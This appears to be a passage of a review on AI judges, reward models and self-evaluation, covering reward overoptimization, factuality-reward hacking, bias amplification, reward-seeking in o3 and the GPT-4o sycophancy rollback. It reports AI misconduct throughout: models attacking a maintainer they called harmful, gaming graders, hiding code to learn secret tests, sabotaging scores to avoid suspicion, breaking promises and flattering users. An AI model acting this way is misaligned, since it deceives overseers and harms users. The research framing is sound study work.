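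Six of the seven models in this experiment, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they called the attack harmful when asked. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed clear evidence of a mismatch. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected it was being tested.

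The models' written reasoning suggests how the mismatch arises. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the attacks included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the model wrote down a judgement only when asked directly. When models did consider possible harm, they sometimes found reasons to dismiss it. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

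The experiment covers variations on a single incident, with some of the models' usual safeguards switched off, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary use. Stopping an agent before a risky action and asking whether it would hurt anyone might still help. The experiment didn't test this, because the copies that answered questions were separate from those that continued the task, and no copy had called the attack harmful just before carrying it out. But a developer can't conclude from a high score on a safety-judging benchmark that a model will act safely.

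### Training models to confess

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to judge its own conduct and report violations. After its answer, the model writes a "confession" in which it lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, reports whether it followed them, and mentions any doubts. During training, the reward for the confession depends only on its honesty, and admitting a violation doesn't lower the reward for the original answer. A model that has cheated on a task therefore gets no extra reward for hiding it.

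The researchers checked the confessions in situations designed to provoke problems such as made-up facts, ignored instructions and cheating on tests. Another language model judged whether each confession admitted what had happened. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. The model often confessed even before the special training, which improved its honesty only modestly.

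The 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. A developer needs to know the share of violations that the model hides or misses, which is one minus the confession's sensitivity. That share would be about 7% if the model broke an instruction in 60% of cases, and 22% if it did so in only 20%. The check also relies on a learned judge, so the judge's errors affect the result.

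Confessions seem most useful for violations that a model can recognise, such as taking a forbidden shortcut, and less promising for mistakes it doesn't notice. A model that recommends aspirin because it overlooked a child's age may well overlook it again when it writes the confession. Confessions can also come too late to prevent harm. A health app could read the confession before showing the answer to a parent, but an agent might confess only after it has submitted malicious code.

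## Judges in use: training targets and deployed systems

A judge can do well on labelled answers and still fail once developers train a chatbot to raise the judge's scores. The labelled test measures the judge's errors on answers already collected, but training moves the chatbot towards whatever answers the judge scores highest, including those the judge overrates.

### How training finds a judge's mistakes

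Suppose a health chatbot drafts answers to the parent's question about fever. One draft in 1,000 recommends aspirin so reassuringly that the judge scores it above every other draft. In a random sample of drafts, the judge would look almost perfect. But if the chatbot generates 16 drafts and shows the highest-scoring one, the parent will see the aspirin answer 1.6% of the time. With 1,000 drafts, this rises to 63%.

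Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. If the aspirin answer scores one point higher than the other answers, and those all score the same, the RLHF formula gives its probability after perfect training. It rises from 0.1% to 13% with $\beta$ at 0.2, and to 96% with $\beta$ at 0.1.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how a chatbot's true quality changes as it is optimised against an imperfect judge. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised GPT-3 chatbots against the smaller models, and scored the results with the large one. The large model's scores rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

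They measured the chatbot's distance from its starting point by KL divergence. This is the average, over the answers the chatbot now gives, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. When a judge picks the best of $n$ drafts, the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ as its square root, true quality followed

$$R_{\text{best of } n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

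Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in DPO. As an illustration, setting $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0.25 gives these results for choosing among drafts:

| Number of drafts | Distance $d$ | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
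| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gain peaks at about 147 drafts, and the draft chosen from 60,000 is hardly better than one chosen from four. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, then confirmed it in an experiment with up to 60,000.

Random errors in a judge's scores needn't cause such a fall. If true quality and the error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, answers that score 4 points above the mean have a true quality that averages 2 points above it. The scores of these answers are too high, but answers with higher scores are still better on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the judge was trained on. For example, a judge may have learned that longer answers are better, which was true of its training data but not of the very long answers that a chatbot writes after optimisation.

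Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. A penalty on distance acted like stopping training early and didn't improve true quality at any given distance, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. Their formula also predicts that if developers split training into $k$ equal stages and train a new reward model on fresh labels before each one, final quality will rise by $\beta d \log k$, assuming every stage behaves like the first. They didn't test this prediction.

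The experiment also leaves out human raters' mistakes, because it measured quality with another reward model. If raters prefer the reassuring aspirin answer, true quality could start to fall much earlier than it does on the curve.

### How much training the labels can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and asked how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. A 70B reward model supplied the labels, and the judges had between 0.6B and 4B parameters. In the researchers' theory, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

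$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows. If $K$ is much smaller than $\ln M$, the developer is leaving improvement unused. If it is much larger, the chatbot is moving further than the data can support and may start exploiting the judge's errors.

Under this formula, the allowed gain grows very slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons allow would take about a trillion comparisons, which is 1,000 to the fourth power. The formula doesn't give a safe distance for a particular chatbot, because the theory simplifies how answers vary and how labels for one prompt help with another.

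As the data grew from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 99% of the variation in peak quality for the smallest judge, while a formula proportional to $M$ explained 57%. Plain $\ln M$ fitted almost as well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy, so the slow growth is better established than the square root. The researchers only selected or reweighted answers that a chatbot had already written, so they still have to confirm the result with chatbots trained by reinforcement learning.

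Overoptimization also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's verdicts and found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

### Rewards that were meant to measure factuality

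Over-optimisation is easiest to see when a judge has a narrow job. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods for training chatbots to be more truthful. They rebuilt each method in its original setting as far as they could, then used each one to train the same chatbot, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and compared the results on shared tests. None of the published results reproduced in full. The shared tests showed only two significant improvements. One was a small gain on a single measure, and the other was an artefact of very short answers.

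The reward in one method, FactGRPO, shows how a factuality score can go wrong. A program splits the answer into $T$ claims and counts the $S$ claims that evidence supports. The main part of the reward is

$$\frac{S}{1+T}$$

Suppose one answer to the parent contains two true claims, that paracetamol can help and that the child should drink plenty, and scores 2/3, or 0.67. Another contains one false claim, that no medicine can lower a fever, and nine true facts about thermometers, and scores 9/11, or 0.82. The full reward also includes a relevance term, but Amatya and colleagues found that the factuality term dominated it. Rewards rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims.

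The other rewards had different faults. These are the results for biographies, where the researchers checked each claim against web search results:

| Chatbot | Claims per answer | Supported claims | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 47.2% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 44.0% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 46.6% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 1.9% |

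KnowRL and FAITH use rewards designed for short questions with known answers. On biographies, KnowRL's answers became longer and less accurate, while FAITH's shrank to almost nothing. Precision is the average share of an answer's claims that have support, and recall compares the number of supported claims with a target of 20. A developer who looked only at precision would have picked FAITH, even though its accuracy on TruthfulQA's misconception questions fell from 41.6% to 17.0%.

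Amatya's team also scored every method's answers with each method's reward. The scores were inconsistent with each other and with the benchmarks. FLAME's reward gave the untrained chatbot's answers higher scores than those of the chatbot trained with FLAME. FactGRPO's reward gave the highest scores to the chatbot trained with FactGRPO, but only because the other chatbots' answers failed its format check.

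The researchers describe the irrelevant claims as reward hacking, or raising the score without doing the intended job. There is strong evidence that FactGRPO's reward permits this, but weaker evidence that training caused it. About 36% of the FactGRPO chatbot's biographies contained such claims, which appears to be the lowest rate among the methods that produced long answers. The FactGRPO run also used only a tenth of the published training, so a full run might have led to more reward hacking or achieved the published gains.

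Like the rewards, the benchmark credited true but irrelevant claims. Removing those claims lowered precision by 11 to 15 points on general instructions, but this correction relied on a learned judge to identify them. When two people checked a sample, nearly all the claims the judge had kept were relevant, but only 55% of those it had removed were irrelevant. The real drop is therefore probably smaller.

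### Biases that come with good answers

A reward model can learn a bias even when raters choose the better answer every time. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrated this in *Alignment Tampering* with a chatbot that usually answered prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that included an irrelevant mention of "AI" or a poor one that didn't. GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers paired the best answer with the worst.

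In 41% of the pairs, only the preferred answer contained "AI", while in 0.12% only the other answer did. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79% of the time, but the reward model trained on these pairs chose the one with "AI" 77% of the time. Further training with either PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, or DPO raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to 100%.

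This happens because one label covers several qualities. If a health chatbot's clearest answers also named one brand of paracetamol, raters who chose the clearest answer would teach the reward model to favour the brand. Hahm and colleagues tested nine other biases, including promotion of Nike, sexism and a desire for self-preservation. All nine became more common when a reward model picked the best of several drafts.

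Selecting drafts with an unbiased judge can still increase the bias. Four outside reward models scored answers without "AI" higher when the content was similar, but using them to select the best draft still made the word more common, because the better drafts contained it. The judges weren't necessarily wrong about quality, since selection no longer increased the bias when the researchers made answers with and without the word equally good.

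The remedies they tried involved a trade-off. Training with two reward models that other researchers had designed to resist manipulation kept the word below 70% of answers, but the resulting chatbots beat the original only 64% and 70% of the time. With a third such model, the word reached 100% of answers and the win rate exceeded 90%.

A chatbot can "tamper" in this sense without intending to manipulate anyone. The researchers built the link between quality and bias into the chatbot, and they leave open whether such links arise naturally. In their most realistic test, they used the biased reward model to train two ordinary chatbots. The share of answers containing "AI" rose from 10.0% to 21.4% for one and from 11.0% to 15.0% for the other. If they used their standard set of 500 test prompts, the second increase could be due to chance.

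In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) found that differences in length between preferred and rejected answers were a major source of bias in judges of legal answers. Their best training mixture, which balanced the lengths and added general examples, raised accuracy by up to 25.6 percentage points over the untrained judge.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

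So far, the chatbot has exploited its judge by trial and error. A more capable model may also form beliefs about what the judge rewards and act on them. This is hard to detect because, whenever the judge rewards helpful behaviour, a model that aims to score well with the judge behaves just like one that aims to help the user.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They then fine-tuned copies of each on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one set of documents, for example, the automatic grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. In the other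 set, the preferences are reversed. The basic measure is

$$\text{gap} = P(\text{double} \mid \text{grader prefers double}) - P(\text{double} \mid \text{users prefer double})$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers converted the rates to log-odds to compare common and rare habits fairly. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap grew from the earliest version to the latest whenever the grader was one of the two parties. It changed much less when the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership.

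They then tried a choice with moral weight. A model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
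| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so most of the change came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. A test that the model expected to reward honesty would therefore have made it look far more honest than it was.

The results come from one training run of one model, and they don't describe the version of o3 that OpenAI released. On two of the four main coding tests, the growth was smaller and less certain. Further evidence comes from models that another organisation had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one test, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points for a cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

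Højmark and colleagues didn't ask these models to judge answers, so the implications for self-judging are inferred. A model that has learned to satisfy a grader has also learned to predict what graders reward. When it judges work like its own, it may rely on that prediction instead of the developer's criteria, and pass the same faults its grader missed. It may also give the verdict it predicts will be rewarded. OpenAI's confessions are exposed to the same problem because a learned judge supplies their reward.

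A developer can test for this by giving the judge answers that a typical grader would accept but the instructions forbid. For instance, some of the cheating models passed their coding tests by editing the tests. If a judge is told to check for cheating and still approves such code, it isn't applying its instructions.

### Models that reward themselves

Some developers train a model on its own verdicts instead of using a separate judge. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on human-written answers and about 1,600 examples of judging. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them out of five. The researchers paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with the lowest and used the pairs for DPO. They repeated the process once with the improved model.

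| Stage | Agreement with human rankings of pairs | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on answers only | 65.1% | – |
| After adding judging examples | 78.7% | 9.9% |
| After one round of self-rewarding | 80.4% | 15.4% |
| After two rounds | 81.7% | 20.4% |

Most of the model's improvement as a judge, 13.6 of 16.6 points, came from training on judging examples that the researchers had selected using human rankings. The two self-rewarding rounds, in which the model trained only on its own answers, added the other three points, and some other measures of judging didn't improve in the last round.

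The improvement in answers is also hard to interpret because GPT-4 decided the wins and the answers became 2.3 times as long. Yuan and colleagues also preferred the later versions in their own blind comparison on 50 instructions. The model's scoring instructions covered relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise but had no separate point for truth or safety, so the aspirin answer could have scored well. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the model's score fell from 35.5 to 31.9 over the two rounds. The researchers ran no safety tests, didn't examine reward hacking and expected the improvement to level off.

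Later work suggests two reasons why it would. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) found that the score gap between a model's chosen and rejected answers shrank to about a ninth of its original size over successive rounds, as the answers became more alike. DPO learns from the contrast between them, so the training signal weakened. As a remedy, the researchers took rejected answers from past versions of the model and chosen answers from future ones.

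The second reason is more serious. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model that trained on its own evaluations improved at first, but its accuracy later collapsed while its reward kept rising. It had apparently learned to write answers that exploited the evaluator's tendency to answer yes. Stopping training early avoided the collapse but did not remove this weakness. Giving the evaluator correct answers for 1% of prompts prevented the collapse.

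*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report on models that simulate the environments in which AI agents work, describes a cruder trick in which a model could raise its judge's score by inserting praise for itself into its output. The developers based part of the reward on fixed rules, which praise couldn't influence.

None of these experiments shows a model's judging improving indefinitely on its own verdicts.

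### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-documented failure in a deployed system happened at OpenAI in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April. The fault was clear by Sunday, and the company began restoring the previous version on Monday.

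The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company didn't publish the weights, but a made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal, with a fixed weight of 1, scores a flattering reply one point below an honest one, while the thumbs signal scores it two points higher. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.4, the honest reply's combined score is 0.2 points higher. Raising that weight to 0.6 puts the flattering reply ahead by 0.2 points, even though each signal's scores stay the same.

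Before the launch, OpenAI's tests on fixed datasets generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and no test in the launch process measured it. OpenAI chose to trust the users' positive response over the experts' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

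The trial with users was a weaker check than it seemed because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward used. A model trained to earn more approval would likely do well on those ratings whether or not its advice was good, so checking a training target requires evidence that wasn't used in training.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when test results are good. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates. It had promised changes to training and to the model's system prompt in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Its published rules already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from those the company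 wanted.

A single case can show that a failure is possible and which checks missed it, but not how often such failures happen. Companies have little reason to describe updates that went well and can't describe faults that nobody noticed. The case is also weak evidence about causes, because OpenAI made several changes at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and reported no test that removed only the thumbs signal. The account comes from the company responsible, but OpenAI's admission of a bad decision is more credible because it reflects poorly on the company.

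### Other cases from frontier models

Højmark and colleagues collect several later cases from developers' and evaluators' reports. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. Anthropic reported that a version of Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A check only for implausibly good results would have missed this.

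These models had inferred something about how they would be checked, which matters for any judge that relies on predictable signs of quality. But this happened during testing or training, and people chose the examples because they were striking, so we can conclude little from them about ordinary use.

Anthropic also monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training. In about 5% of sampled episodes, it found signs that the model was thinking about a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. This is better evidence of frequency than a single transcript, but it depends on the monitor's accuracy. If the model had never thought about a grader, a monitor that wrongly flagged 5% of episodes would have produced the same figure.
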